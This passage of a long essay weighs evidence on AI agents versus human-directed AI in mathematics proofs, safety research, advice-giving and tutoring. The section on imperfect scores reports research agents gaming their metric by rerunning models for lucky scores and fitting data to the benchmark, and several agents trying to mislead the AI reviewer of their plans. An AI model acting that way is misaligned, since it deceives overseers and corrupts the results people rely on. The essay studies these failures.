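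People contributed both before and after the search. Aaronson and Ambainis had posed the question in 2009 and shown why the answer would matter for quantum computing, and the proof built on ideas from several other mathematicians. Afterwards, experts explained the proof, and Aaronson corrected a computer scientist who had told 137,000 followers on X that the result ended the dream of quantum supremacy, meaning quantum computers that do what ordinary ones can't. Aaronson replied that it ruled out only one kind of speedup, which he and Ambainis had already expected not to exist, and that it did not affect the quantum algorithm for factoring large numbers. Someone who read the Lean certificate could be sure that the theorem was true and still badly misunderstand what it means.

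### The precedent of advanced chess

Advanced chess, in which people play in partnership with programs, is the obvious precedent for people leaving the search to machines. According to Branwen's history of it, the human partners ended up contributing little except mistakes. The game was just as checkable throughout, but people had less to add as the programs improved.

Proof search may be following the same path. In the 2025 trial by Collins and colleagues, most participants still did the bulk of the formalization themselves. A year later, OpenAI's staff were moving thousands of agents from one whole problem to another. In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) write that a language model can now produce a decent, sometimes excellent, result within an hour, with little or no help from a mathematician.

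In chess, however, a partner who overrules the computer can lose the game with one bad move. In mathematics, a bad suggestion to a theorem prover wastes time and computing power, but Lean rejects false steps no matter who proposes them. Human partners in mathematics could therefore stop being useful without doing much harm, and people who enjoy the work would have less reason to step aside.

The other difference is that the rules of chess define winning, while mathematicians have to decide which theorems are worth proving. A proof checker can't help them decide, because it accepts any valid proof, whether the theorem is dull or profound. We can learn little from chess about whether people will keep making this decision, because chess players never had to make it.

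### Choosing problems and understanding answers

Many mathematicians think proving theorems was never the main purpose of their work. Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics, signed the declaration that Tao (2026) posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that AI can solve major open problems, but they describe solving problems as a proxy for understanding. Famous problems used to be useful landmarks because solving them almost always produced new ideas. Mathematicians would then spend years discussing and simplifying those ideas until students could learn them from a textbook. The medalists fear that a flood of hastily announced solutions will disrupt this process.

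Two weeks after the announcement of OpenAI's proof, mathematicians said they were learning little from the solution (Brumfiel, 2026, *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*). The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, is an even more extreme case. Alpöge, who produced it with Anthropic's Claude, announced it in four pages and published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean (Pagel, 2026, *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*). At one line a second, reading it would take about 590 eight-hour days. Tao expects mathematicians to need some time to work out its argument.

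People still have plenty to do in mathematics, but it is less certain that they will keep directing AI. That may depend on whether the task is choosing problems, judging their importance or understanding the results.

**Choosing the problem.** People had chosen all the famous targets of 2026 long before the agents arrived. The Clay Institute published its list in 2000, and the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture dates from 2009. The results therefore provide very little evidence about whether AI can pose questions of similar quality. They do suggest that choosing from an existing list is a small contribution, since anyone can tell 10,000 agents to try all the Millennium problems. Finding a promising approach is a larger contribution, but rivals can easily copy the approach. After OpenAI's announcement, Tao warned that even a rumor about someone's research could now set off a huge AI effort on the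 same problem, and that mathematicians might stop sharing promising ideas in response.

Guo (2026), in *Evaluating mathematical merit*, proposes a way to assign credit that also works as a test of what is left for people. When judging a paper as a human contribution, Guo would subtract everything that standard AI tools could reproduce, even if a person did it by hand. What remains might include choosing the problem, reformulating it, creating new concepts or taking responsibility for the result. The remainder depends on the tools available at the time, so a contribution that earns credit this year, even the choice of problem, may earn none the next.

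**Judging what matters.** There is no checker for whether a theorem is important, so training on proofs alone doesn't directly improve AI's ability to judge importance. This is the best argument for expecting people to keep that job for some time, but it doesn't show that AI will stay bad at it. In a related objection, M. Levent Doğan, a mathematician in Munich, questions the assumption that AI will become extremely good at proving theorems while its other mathematical abilities stay behind (Proofs and Prompts, *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”*, 2026). He also notes that universities have long rewarded mathematicians for the number of papers they produce. If people use output as a substitute for importance, they may hand over the judgment before AI is any good at it.

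**Understanding the result** seems the most secure role for people, because no machine can do it for them. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) gives an example of what people gain from working on a problem themselves. At about age 11, he tried to prove the case of Fermat's Last Theorem that involves cubes. He discovered that repeatedly taking differences between consecutive $n$th powers always ends in a constant, $n!$, which for cubes is 3 × 2 × 1 = 6. For example, the cubes 1, 8, 27 and 64 differ by 7, 19 and 37, which differ by 12 and 18, which differ by 6. He didn't prove the theorem, and Euler had settled the case for cubes more than 200 years earlier, but Gowers learned a lot from trying.

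People can want this kind of understanding however good AI becomes, but how much of it they want is a separate question. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind whose reply appears beside Doğan's, calls understanding "in some sense, a luxury". Mathematicians already build on theorems they haven't fully understood, and he thinks they can do the same with machine-generated proofs that a checker has verified. The Oxford mathematician András Juhász wants to protect people's ability to understand and explore mathematics, but in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026) he argues against keeping problems unsolved just to protect a familiar way of working.

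If understanding is what lasts, that supports the objection less than it first appears to, because the objection depends on people continuing to direct AI in checkable fields. Someone who studies a finished proof is active and may learn a great deal, even if an autonomous agent did all the proving. Etingof and Gerovitch imagine roughly this change in the profession. They want mathematicians to stop competing with machines at producing theorems and to concentrate on deep understanding, judgment and communication.

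Such a division of labor would, however, create demand for tools that explain proofs, suggest simpler arguments and answer readers' questions. People would direct these tools, whose output would be hard to check because Lean can confirm a theorem but not that an explanation has helped anyone. Success with autonomous agents in the checkable part of mathematics could therefore make tools that support human judgment more valuable without making them easier to train.

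Human direction might also affect how well people understand the result. Tao's ranking of the November proofs fits this idea, since he put the readable Euler paper first, the rougher Navier–Stokes paper second, and the Lean-only Riemann proof last. People who have guided an argument may find it easier to explain. But the Riemann proof is also enormous, and the Euler paper may be clearer because more time went into writing it.

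### Records and fair comparisons

Better records of each run would help settle how much people still direct the agents. A useful log would list who chose the problem, the first prompt, and every later message from a person and its effect on the search. It would also distinguish mathematical hints ("try a vortex that stretches as it shrinks") from decisions about resources ("move 5,000 agents to this problem"). Researchers could then see whether hints become rarer with each new model, which would resemble the history of chess, or whether people keep giving them because they work.

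Even complete logs wouldn't show what would have happened without the interventions. For that, researchers would have to run the same system on the same problems with and without human direction. Pairs of results that already exist are suggestive at best. On November 23, Anthropic and OpenAI both released proofs of a conjecture known as VP ≠ VNP, as Aaronson (2026) relates in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*. It concerns the permanent, a quantity that resembles the determinant of a matrix but has only plus signs. For a matrix with rows $(a, b)$ and $(c, d)$, the determinant is $ad - bc$ and the permanent is $ad + bc$. There are efficient ways to compute the determinant of a large matrix using only addition and multiplication. The theorem rules them out for the permanent. For an $n \times n$ matrix, the two companies proved that the number of operations must be at least

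$$\text{Anthropic: } e^{\Omega\left((\log n)^{4/3}\right)} \qquad\qquad \text{OpenAI: } e^{\Omega\left((\log n)^{5/4}\right)}$$

where $\Omega$ means "at least some constant times". Both bounds eventually exceed every fixed power of $n$, because $n^k = e^{k \log n}$ and the exponents here grow faster than $\log n$. Anthropic's bound is the stronger one. But the companies used different systems, so the gap could come from the model, the computing power, the direction or luck.

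A fair test would keep the model, the tools and the computing budget the same and change only who directs the search. In one set of runs, the agents would receive only the problem. In another, a mathematician could read their progress and redirect them at any time. In a third, a second AI model would replace the mathematician, since a search may benefit from a director even if the director isn't human. OpenAI's representatives said that an effort like theirs would cost a customer $15 million, so researchers would have to use smaller problems, perhaps ones that 100 agents can solve in two days. They should count the problems solved, and also ask mathematicians who took no part in the runs to explain each proof and apply its ideas to a new problem. If human direction didn't change the number of proofs but produced proofs that other people could learn more from, a score based on Lean alone would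 not measure that benefit.

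## How agents and advisers perform where results are hard to check

In formal mathematics, the proof checker Lean rejects false steps, so people can leave an agent alone for days and still trust the theorem it proves. Most work has no similar check. If agents do badly at hard-to-check work while AI advisers do well, people have a good reason to keep directing AI there. If both do badly, the problem is mostly the work itself rather than the agents' autonomy.

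AI safety research is a useful case because it includes tasks that are easy to score and tasks that are very hard to score, and researchers have recently tested AI on both.

### The same model as agent and adviser

AI models sometimes agree with a user who is wrong, state things they have reason to think are false, or obey instructions hidden in a web page. Public benchmarks measure many of these failures. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents try to reduce ten of them. Five agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, worked in parallel on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent repeatedly proposed a training method, used it to train a small open model for about half an hour, and received a score. The agents shared a leaderboard and a forum, so they could build on each other's results.

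For each benchmark $b$, the score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

$$\text{closed}(b) = \frac{\text{score}_b - \text{baseline}_b}{\text{optimum}_b - \text{baseline}_b}$$

Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the shares of the gap closed, which discouraged them from neglecting one benchmark to do well on the others. For example, a method that closes 80%, 80% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks has an ordinary average of 57% but a geometric mean of 40%. A method also failed if it clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

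The share of the gap that the best methods closed ranged from 26% for sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) to 96% for reward hacking. For each of the ten failures, the top method also improved the model's score on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers* describes an earlier experiment with a similar outcome. Agents recovered 97% of the gap between a baseline and a model trained on correct answers, after 800 hours of agent time at a cost of about $18,000.

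Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 safety researchers, who had up to eight hours to develop each one. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures that the ideas covered, after 6.4 hours of searching on average. For deception, Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that agents closed 85% of the gap and human researchers 20%. The comparison favors the agents because the researchers submitted their ideas without seeing any results, while the agents typically tried more than 150 methods per failure and kept the best. Chen and colleagues don't treat it as a direct comparison. They suggest that people choose or build the benchmarks, agents find promising methods, and people refine those methods.

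The second test is about advice. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked AI models to read two proposals for safety research and pick the better one. A model that did this well would be a valuable tool for helping people choose projects, since a poor choice can waste months.

Such a question has no answer key, so Baig and colleagues used the opinions of ten safety researchers. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and four researchers scored each one from 1 to 5. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher scored at least two points apart with strong confidence.

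Scores from other researchers favored the same proposal 77% of the time. The best AI model, Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and the other models' results could not be distinguished from guessing. With so few pairs, each model's result is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way. Opus 5, released after Fable 5, scored near chance, so a newer model isn't necessarily better at this.

Opus 4.8, the model that had powered the successful agents, also scored near chance, so the contrast isn't due to a weaker model. But the two tests differ in the number of attempts as well as in how easy the results are to check. The agents could recover from poor judgment because they could see from the leaderboard within the hour that an idea was bad, and they had many more attempts. An adviser on TASTE gives one opinion and never learns whether it was right. It is quite possible that the agents would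 also do badly if they had to pick a single method and never saw its score.

TASTE shows that advisers also struggle with work that is hard to check, so the failures of autonomous agents on such work don't show that the same model would do fine as a tool.

### How good are the human judges?

The researchers found the task hard too. Before the discussions, their preferences matched those of other researchers only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. The 77% applies only to pairs in which at least one person saw a clear winner. Agreement was 83% on a stricter measure, which uses only the 50 of the 92 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals.

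Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions to find out why people disagreed. In 17% of cases, someone had misread the proposal. More often, people had different expectations about the world, such as how well a technique would generalize (23%), or gave different weights to importance, novelty and the chance of success (21%). Careful reading can prevent misreadings, but the other disagreements would remain even among careful experts. An AI model trained to match one group of researchers would inherit that group's expectations.

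A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor the models had enough time. The researchers spent 90 minutes reading and scoring 15 proposals, then an hour discussing them, or about ten minutes per proposal. The models used few tokens and couldn't search the web. More time might help both, though more thinking has helped the models unevenly. Fable 5 improved from 48% at its lowest effort to 60% at its highest, but it was the only model to benefit in both formats that Baig and colleagues tried.

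Some of the models' errors look correctable. The researchers and the models had the same instructions not to focus on how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, but the models focused on it anyway. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, the models' accuracy rose by 17 percentage points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question. On the other 74 pairs, Fable 5 reached 69% accuracy. This suggests that part of the weakness is a habit of answering the question as asked, which is usually helpful in an assistant but unhelpful in this task.

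### Judgment that results can score

Advice is easier to evaluate when someone acts on it and measures the result. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) evaluates AI models' decisions about experiments this way. The model receives a research problem and decides which experiment to run. A separate coding agent, the same for every model, runs the experiment and reports the results. The model then interprets them and chooses the next experiment, until it has used 40 hours on an H100, a powerful AI chip, or 120 hours have passed.

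The measure is efficiency. If an expert needs 20 hours of computing to reach a certain score and a model needs 10, the model gets a multiplier of 2. Sherburn recruited 24 experts for the eight tasks and compared the models with the best expert attempt on each. Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, at about a thirtieth of the experts' average cost per run. The 95% confidence interval for the multiplier is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, but entirely above 1.

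The trend in Sherburn's data also depends heavily on which of two legitimate measures is used. Since December 2025, the multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months, compared with every 14 months before that. Final performance, however, has kept doubling every 14.6 months. A likely reason for the difference is that extra computing brings smaller and smaller gains late in a run. If doubling the computing adds only two points, a model that scores four points higher has a multiplier of 4.

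TasteVal and TASTE test different decisions. In TasteVal, people have already chosen the problem and a way of scoring success, while TASTE tests judgments about whether a project is worth doing at all. AI did better where it could see results, which fits verifier's law, but this doesn't show that agents have an advantage over tools. The model in TasteVal only suggests what to try and interprets the results, so if a scientist ran the experiments and could reject its suggestions, the same model would be an adviser with the same skill.

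Researchers can also score judgment against the decisions of academic journals, without waiting for an experiment. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) did this in *Machines acquire scientific taste from institutional traces*. They asked eleven leading models to sort pitches for management research into four levels of quality. The models averaged 31%, compared with about 25% for random guessing. Models given further training on journals' publication decisions judged the pitches better than both the leading models and human experts.

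That is encouraging for judgment-support tools because journals, courts and funding bodies have made millions of decisions that models can be trained on. But a model trained this way learns what institutions accept. If editors have favored fashionable topics, the model will probably favor them too, and doing so will raise its benchmark score.

*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents the research literature as it stood in 2025, had them write proposals, and compared more than 90,000 of these with what researchers in the same fields published in 2026. The agents matched the human communities on broad directions but were far behind on concrete approaches. The measure favors conformity, since an excellent idea that nobody pursued in 2026 would get a low score. Still, the result suggests that agents that choose their own research have some of the same trouble as advisers choosing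 between other people's proposals.

### Agents on open-ended work

The evaluation organization METR has tested AI on both kinds of task. It is known for measuring time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long skilled people take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time, which is different from the number of actions in an attempt. In the November 2026 update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, the best public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers.

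The update also included tasks that call for more judgment. In one, models had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff didn't consider any of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). This task resembles an agent's work, because the model has to produce a finished product. In another, models had to score philosophical arguments, and they did worse than people. That is closer to an adviser's work, because the model only assesses what someone else has written.

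Models are getting better at designing evaluations, though. METR rates newer ones such as Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". Presumably, an evaluation can meet a minimum standard without being one that METR's researchers would want to run. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish, so one can't conclude much from the speed of this change.

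Evidence from inside AI companies is less controlled but covers work that people actually wanted done. OpenAI has reported that its models do worse on real tasks that employees assign than on METR's original tasks, which are easier to check. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam estimated the gap using internal data from OpenAI and Google. He compared the length of task that models complete 80% of the time in that data with the length that benchmark results would predict for equally capable models. The predicted length was 33 times the observed length for OpenAI and 41 times for Google.

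The difficulty of checking results is only one possible explanation for that difference. Real tasks often come with vague instructions and depend on background that only colleagues know. Employees may also save the awkward jobs for AI, or give up on an attempt that a benchmark would have let run to the end. And much of the work inside these companies is coding, which is relatively easy to check. Naam's figures are a good reason to distrust forecasts that extend benchmark trends to the workplace, but we can't tell from them how much worse an agent performs when its results are hard to check.

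These findings also bear on whether skill at checkable tasks carries over to other work. If it carried over fully, developers could get good advisers on pension reform by training models on mathematics and code. The improvement on METR's design task suggests that some skill carries over, but TASTE suggests that it may not be much. Baig and colleagues point out that Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol were near chance at judging proposals even though they were among the best models on general agent benchmarks. Neither result isolates the effect of reinforcement learning, because each new model also differs from the last in its data, size and other training.

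Whether training on checkable tasks helps a model where results are hard to check probably depends on the skill. Checking one's own reasoning for contradictions is useful in both a proof and a policy memo, but proving theorems doesn't give a model practice at judging which research problem will matter in five years. More reasoning helped Fable 5 on TASTE, so general reasoning skill is useful there, but the model still didn't reach the researchers' level.

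### When a score is only roughly right

Many tasks have a useful but imperfect score. These can be harder to manage than tasks with no score, because the agent can appear to be making progress when it isn't.

One problem is that an agent can raise its score by chance. Suppose measurement noise typically moves a method's score by 2 points. If an agent tests the same method ten times and keeps the best result, it will gain about 3 points on average without improving anything. Some of Chen and colleagues' agents did this. Of the 1,601 methods the agents tried, the researchers flagged 39, or 2.4%, as cheating, and 26 of these were reruns of an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier score. One agent described its approach as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Ten cases involved training data that imitated the benchmark's format, and in eight the agent tried to mislead the AI system that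 reviewed its plans. Some cases belonged to more than one category. None of the 39 became a method that Chen and colleagues reported.

An honest search has a milder version of the same problem. If 150 methods were equally good and the noise was again 2 points, the highest score would be about 5 points too high on average. This is why Chen and colleagues needed a benchmark that the agents couldn't see. They also found that when agents tried to improve their score on only one benchmark, the gains didn't generalize.

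Human reviewers may not notice such problems. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three similar projects at the organization Arcadia Impact. Each run produced a couple of hundred sets of proposed code changes, full of jargon, and researchers who looked through them often misunderstood what had happened. When told to raise a score, the agents sometimes cheated brazenly, and it was hard to predict when. In other cases they followed the metric but missed the point of the task, which is harder to spot because it breaks no rule.

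An imperfect score is probably more dangerous when used by an agent than when used with an adviser. An agent that tries 150 methods is searching for whatever scores well, including methods that do so only because the score is flawed. A flawed score can do far less harm when a researcher asks an adviser for one method and considers whether it makes sense. But someone who asks the adviser for 150 suggestions and runs whichever scores highest is doing the same search by hand. An adviser can also learn during training to exploit a flawed score.

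In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) consider research that has no reliable score. They worry about companies using AI agents to assess whether the next AI system is safe. Even if the agents are not trying to deceive anyone, their research could convince people that a dangerous system is safe.

Part of the reason is that errors in different studies can share a cause. Agents that are copies of one model have the same training and are likely to make the same mistakes. Suppose $n$ studies estimate a risk, each with a typical error of $\sigma$, and the errors have a correlation of $\rho$. The typical error of their average is then

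$$\sigma\sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}}$$

If the errors of 100 studies are uncorrelated, the standard error of their average is $0.1\sigma$, a tenth of a single study's. If the errors have a correlation of 0.2, it is about $0.46\sigma$, and adding thousands more studies would hardly reduce it. Anyone who assumed the studies were independent would be far too confident in the result. Agents make it easy to produce more studies, but extra studies add little when their errors are correlated.

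Bowkis and colleagues expect hard-to-supervise research to contain systematic, undetected errors whether people or agents do it, and they note that human researchers share biases too. The argument also applies to AI advice, because if 100 researchers ask the same model how to design their studies, their mistakes may become correlated even though each of them directs their own work. Human direction helps only to the extent that people bring different assumptions or notice when the advice is wrong.

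### Comparing autonomous and human-directed work

This evidence suggests that agents and advisers both perform worse when results are hard to check. It doesn't show which declines more, because almost none of the studies had the same model do the same task with and without a person directing it.

*Collaborative Gym*, by Shao, Samuel and colleagues (2024), is an early exception. They had AI agents plan trips, analyze tables of data and write the related-work section of a research paper. The agent either worked alone or shared a workspace with a person, where both could act or send messages at any time. Real users who judged the finished work preferred the collaborative version to the autonomous one in 86% of cases for travel plans, 74% for data analysis and 66% for related work.

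These results favor human involvement on tasks that are mostly hard to check, but they come from much weaker models than today's and exclude attempts that never produced a finished result. It is also unclear why human involvement helped. The margin may have been widest for travel plans because an agent working alone has to guess what the traveler already knows, such as whether they prefer museums or beaches. If so, there is a lasting reason to ask people what they want, but not necessarily to have them direct how the agent does the work. People may also prefer a plan simply because they helped to make it.

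By contrast, in a more recent comparison on a checkable task, Chen and colleagues found little benefit from starting agents with a researcher's idea. They launched 30 runs with such an idea and 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. Agents given an idea had to implement it faithfully before they could modify or abandon it. Both groups reached similar scores. Giving five agents five different human ideas didn't help either.

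In that study, people had no influence after the first idea, and agents in either group would soon have recovered from a bad start by using the leaderboard. Every agent also began by reading a survey of research by people. In a single trial on sycophancy, agents closed 29.4% of the gap with the survey and 20.7% without it. The agents evidently did not need a person to choose their starting point, but they still benefited from what people had already learned.

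METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) is a better example of a controlled test. METR gave participants eight hours of active working time to make a program for training AI run faster, and randomly assigned them either Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Everyone had the same task and amount of time, so the difference between the groups is good evidence about the models. To study autonomy, researchers would keep the model fixed and randomly assign how much a person directs it.

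They would also have to vary how easy the results are to check, ideally without changing the task. Experimenters could adapt Chen and colleagues' setup by showing the leaderboard to the agents and any people directing them in only half of the runs, and hiding all scores until the end in the rest. Hiding the scores would make the results hard to check for whoever is doing the task, but the experimenters could still measure them exactly.

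Here is an invented set of average scores from such an experiment:

| | Scores visible during the work | Scores hidden during the work |
|---|---|---|
| The agent works alone | 60 | 30 |
| A person directs the same model | 62 | 45 |

Hiding the scores hurts both versions. But the person adds only 2 points when the scores are visible and 15 when they are hidden. The difference between these two gains, 13 points, measures how much more human direction is worth when results are hard to check. If $Q$ is the average score, the general formula is

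$$D = \left(Q_{\text{directed, hidden}} - Q_{\text{alone, hidden}}\right) - \left(Q_{\text{directed, visible}} - Q_{\text{alone, visible}}\right)$$

A large positive $D$ would support the claim that checkable work suits agents in particular. A value near zero would mean that hiding the scores hurts agents and human-directed tools about equally, as the objection predicts. $D$ could also be negative, because people might direct the work worse than the model would on its own when neither can see the scores. TASTE gives some reason to take this possibility seriously, since its researchers often disagreed with each other about which projects were promising.

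The result would depend on who directs the agent, so the experiment should include people with different levels of expertise and record what they change. It would also depend on the budget. Chen and colleagues paid about $4 an hour to run an agent and $150 an hour for a researcher's time, so an hour of human direction cost as much as about 37 hours of agent time. Giving both versions the same computing time would show what a person adds, while giving both the same amount of money would show whether a company would pay for it. A person could improve the work when computing time is equal, yet the agent alone could still do better when spending is equal.

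Hiding the scores changes what the system can see while it works, but not how its developers trained it. A model that has learned to rely on frequent test results might do unusually badly without them. To find out whether training is responsible, researchers would have to repeat the experiment with the same model before and after reinforcement learning on checkable tasks.

Some work, such as advice on pension reform, has no score that researchers could hide, so they would have to ask independent experts to compare the results without knowing whether a person had directed the AI. TASTE suggests that these experts should discuss their disagreements before reaching a verdict and report how confident they are. Even then, the experiment would need many cases. If expert verdicts are right only about three-quarters of the time, a version that is truly better in 60% of cases will appear better in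 only 55%. This halves its apparent advantage over an even split, so detecting it takes roughly four times as many comparisons.

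## Training AI with checkable rewards to help a person

Comparing finished systems can show how useful human direction is, but not whether RL can produce a system that is good at helping people. Since real people can't take part in every rollout, researchers who train models for tutoring and collaborative writing have had another language model play the person. In forecasting, later events show how good the advice was, so training doesn't need a real or simulated person.

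### Tutors that hold back the answer

A pupil who gets the full solution has nothing left to work out, so a model that is good at answering questions can be a poor tutor. Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, used RL to train a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, as a mathematics tutor. Another small model, Llama-3.1-8B, played the student. The training set had 10,000 problems that the student model could solve alone between 1% and 60% of the time. For each problem, tutor and student held eight separate conversations of up to 16 turns. After each one, the student attempted the problem several times and a program checked its answers. The tutor's reward was

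$$r = r_{\text{sol}} + \lambda\,(r_{\text{ped}} - 1)$$

Here $r_{\text{sol}}$ is the share of the student's answers that were right. AI judges read the conversation, and $r_{\text{ped}}$ is 1 if they all approve of the teaching and 0 if any objects, for instance because the tutor revealed the solution. $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. If the student gets 6 of 8 answers right and $\lambda$ is 0.75, the tutor's reward is 0.75 if the judges accept the conversation and 0 if they reject it.

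The trained tutors then worked with the simulated student on 500 new problems:

| Tutor | Rise in the student's success rate | Conversations that gave away the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 11.3 points | 29.3% |
| RL with no penalty | 36.2 points | 89.5% |
| RL with $\lambda = 0.75$ | 25.3 points | 10.6% |
| RL with $\lambda = 1.5$ | 21.2 points | 5.4% |

The version with no penalty lends some support to the original argument. It was rewarded only for the checkable part, whether the student ended up with the right number, and the easiest way to get that reward was to do the problem for the student. Adding a penalty made the model act much more like a tutor, but the penalty came from AI judges. A program could search the tutor's messages for the final answer, but it would miss subtler leaks. For example, tutors trained with a low penalty sometimes asked questions like "2+3=?", which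 left the student only the last bit of arithmetic. The checkable part was still useful, because a version with no reward for correct answers raised the student's success rate by only 7.6 points.

A higher success rate doesn't mean that the student model learned anything, because it could still see the conversation when it answered. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues didn't test the tutor on real students. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 88 studies of tutoring with language models and found that only 10 measured whether people learned. Only one of those 10 tested whether people could apply what they learned to new material or still remembered it later.

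The best evidence from real students comes from a different use of RL. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial with 770 students in a five-month Python course at ten Taipei high schools. All the students had the same chatbot, which was instructed not to give answers to those who hadn't yet made a real effort. Half the students worked through a fixed sequence of problems, from easy to hard. For the other half, an RL algorithm chose the difficulty of each next problem. It estimated each student's skill from their code and chats, simulated their progress under many sequences, and chose the first problem of the best one.

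The students with the personalized sequence scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on a written exam taken without AI. The standard error was 0.067, so the true effect could be close to zero or nearly twice as large. Beginners gained 0.215 standard deviations, and students who already knew some Python gained almost nothing. The exam tested what students could do on their own, which is a much better measure of help than whether they solved a problem with the tutor present. But RL only selected the exercises and didn't train the chatbot. The Hechinger Report also notes that the students were volunteers, who may be more willing than most to keep practicing.

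### Rewards from the rest of a conversation

Language models often answer a vague request immediately, even when a question would serve the user better. In one example from *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025), a user wanted a program that splits a text file into words. The untrained model left out common words such as "the" without being told to, and its final program was wrong. The trained model first asked what the user wanted, and its program passed all the tests.

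If developers score each response separately, a clarifying question earns nothing for solving the task, since it contains no solution. Wu and colleagues instead scored a response by how the conversation went afterwards. GPT-4o-mini played a user with a hidden goal and continued the conversation for a few turns. The reward for a response $m$ was the average over these simulated continuations:

$$\mathrm{MR}(m) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,\text{task success} - \text{length penalty} + \text{engagement}\,]$$

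For code, task success meant passing tests. For documents, it meant similarity to an article the simulated user had in mind. An AI judge scored engagement, so this reward was also only partly checkable.

The team trained Llama-3.1-8B this way and compared it with the same model only instructed to ask more questions. With simulated users, the version that did best on mathematics solved 16.5% of the problems, against 12.5% for the instructed model. On coding, it solved 13% against 11%. Wu and colleagues then had 201 people write a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement with one of the assistants. They report that the training raised users' satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time they spent by 10.4%.

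The model also learned to ask for clarification too often. In one test, it asked for clarification on 53% of ambiguous questions after training, up from 16%, but also on 28% of clear ones, up from 10%. One participant in the writing study complained that it asked for information they had already given.

The nearest thing to a replication had a less encouraging result. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, followed the same protocol for their writing study, with 283 people. They trained one assistant with a language model that had instructions to act like a user. They trained another with a simulator that had learned from real people's messages to chatbots. Participants saw responses from two assistants side by side and chose the better one:

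| Assistant trained with | How often people preferred it to the untrained assistant | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| A role-playing model | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9% |
| A simulator that learned from real users | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8% |

Training with the role-playing model raised the assistant's average score with that simulated user from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100, but it made no detectable difference to real people. The assistant had evidently learned to do well with that particular simulated user.

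This doesn't refute the *CollabLLM* result, because Suh and colleagues used a smaller model from another family and took the whole reward from AI judges. A reward that includes test results may be harder to raise without helping anyone. On a separate benchmark built from real conversations, the more realistic simulator helped most in creative writing, role-play and editing, and gave no clear advantage in mathematics or coding. So a realistic simulated user seems to matter most for the tasks that are hardest to check.

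### How simulated users differ from people

Simulated users tend to be too easy to help. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) gives an example from customer service. A simulated customer may begin with her full name, email address, order number and purchase date, while a real one typically says she needs help with a return under "Sarah". The simulated customers were also wordier and more polite than real ones. An assistant trained with them gets little practice at finding out what someone needs or dealing with someone who is annoyed.

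Using a stronger model to play the user may not produce a better assistant. When Suh and colleagues had larger models role-play the user, the resulting assistants were not significantly better. A larger simulator did produce a better assistant when it had been trained on real users' messages.

*SimulatorArena* (2025) is more encouraging. It finds that simulated users can be an effective, inexpensive substitute for people in evaluating assistants. Training demands more of a simulator than evaluation does, however, because RL reinforces whatever behavior earns reward, including behavior that only works on the simulator. *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (2026) similarly warns that it is hard to know whether a tutoring system built with simulated students is reliable until someone has thoroughly tested the simulated students.

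One remedy is to build the simulator from records of real people. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *StudentSim*, did this for chess, using games that people had played online. Their tutor explained a mistake that a real player had made. A simulated player then chose a new move, and the chess engine Stockfish scored how much better it was than the old one. The reward thus depended on what the student did next, and a program could still calculate it. Competitive chess players rated the explanations without knowing which tutor had written them:

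| Tutor | Explanations with no misleading error | Quality of guidance (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| No RL | 75.7% | 2.99 |
| RL with GPT-5.4 as the student | 71.6% | 3.08 |
| RL with the simulator that learned from real games | 90.5% | 3.31 |

The comparison favors the more realistic simulator, but the simulator may not account for the whole difference. The best tutor's reward also included a penalty for misdescribing the board and a score for using the intended teaching style, which the GPT-5.4 version didn't have. The comparison also relies on only 74 ratings from eight people.

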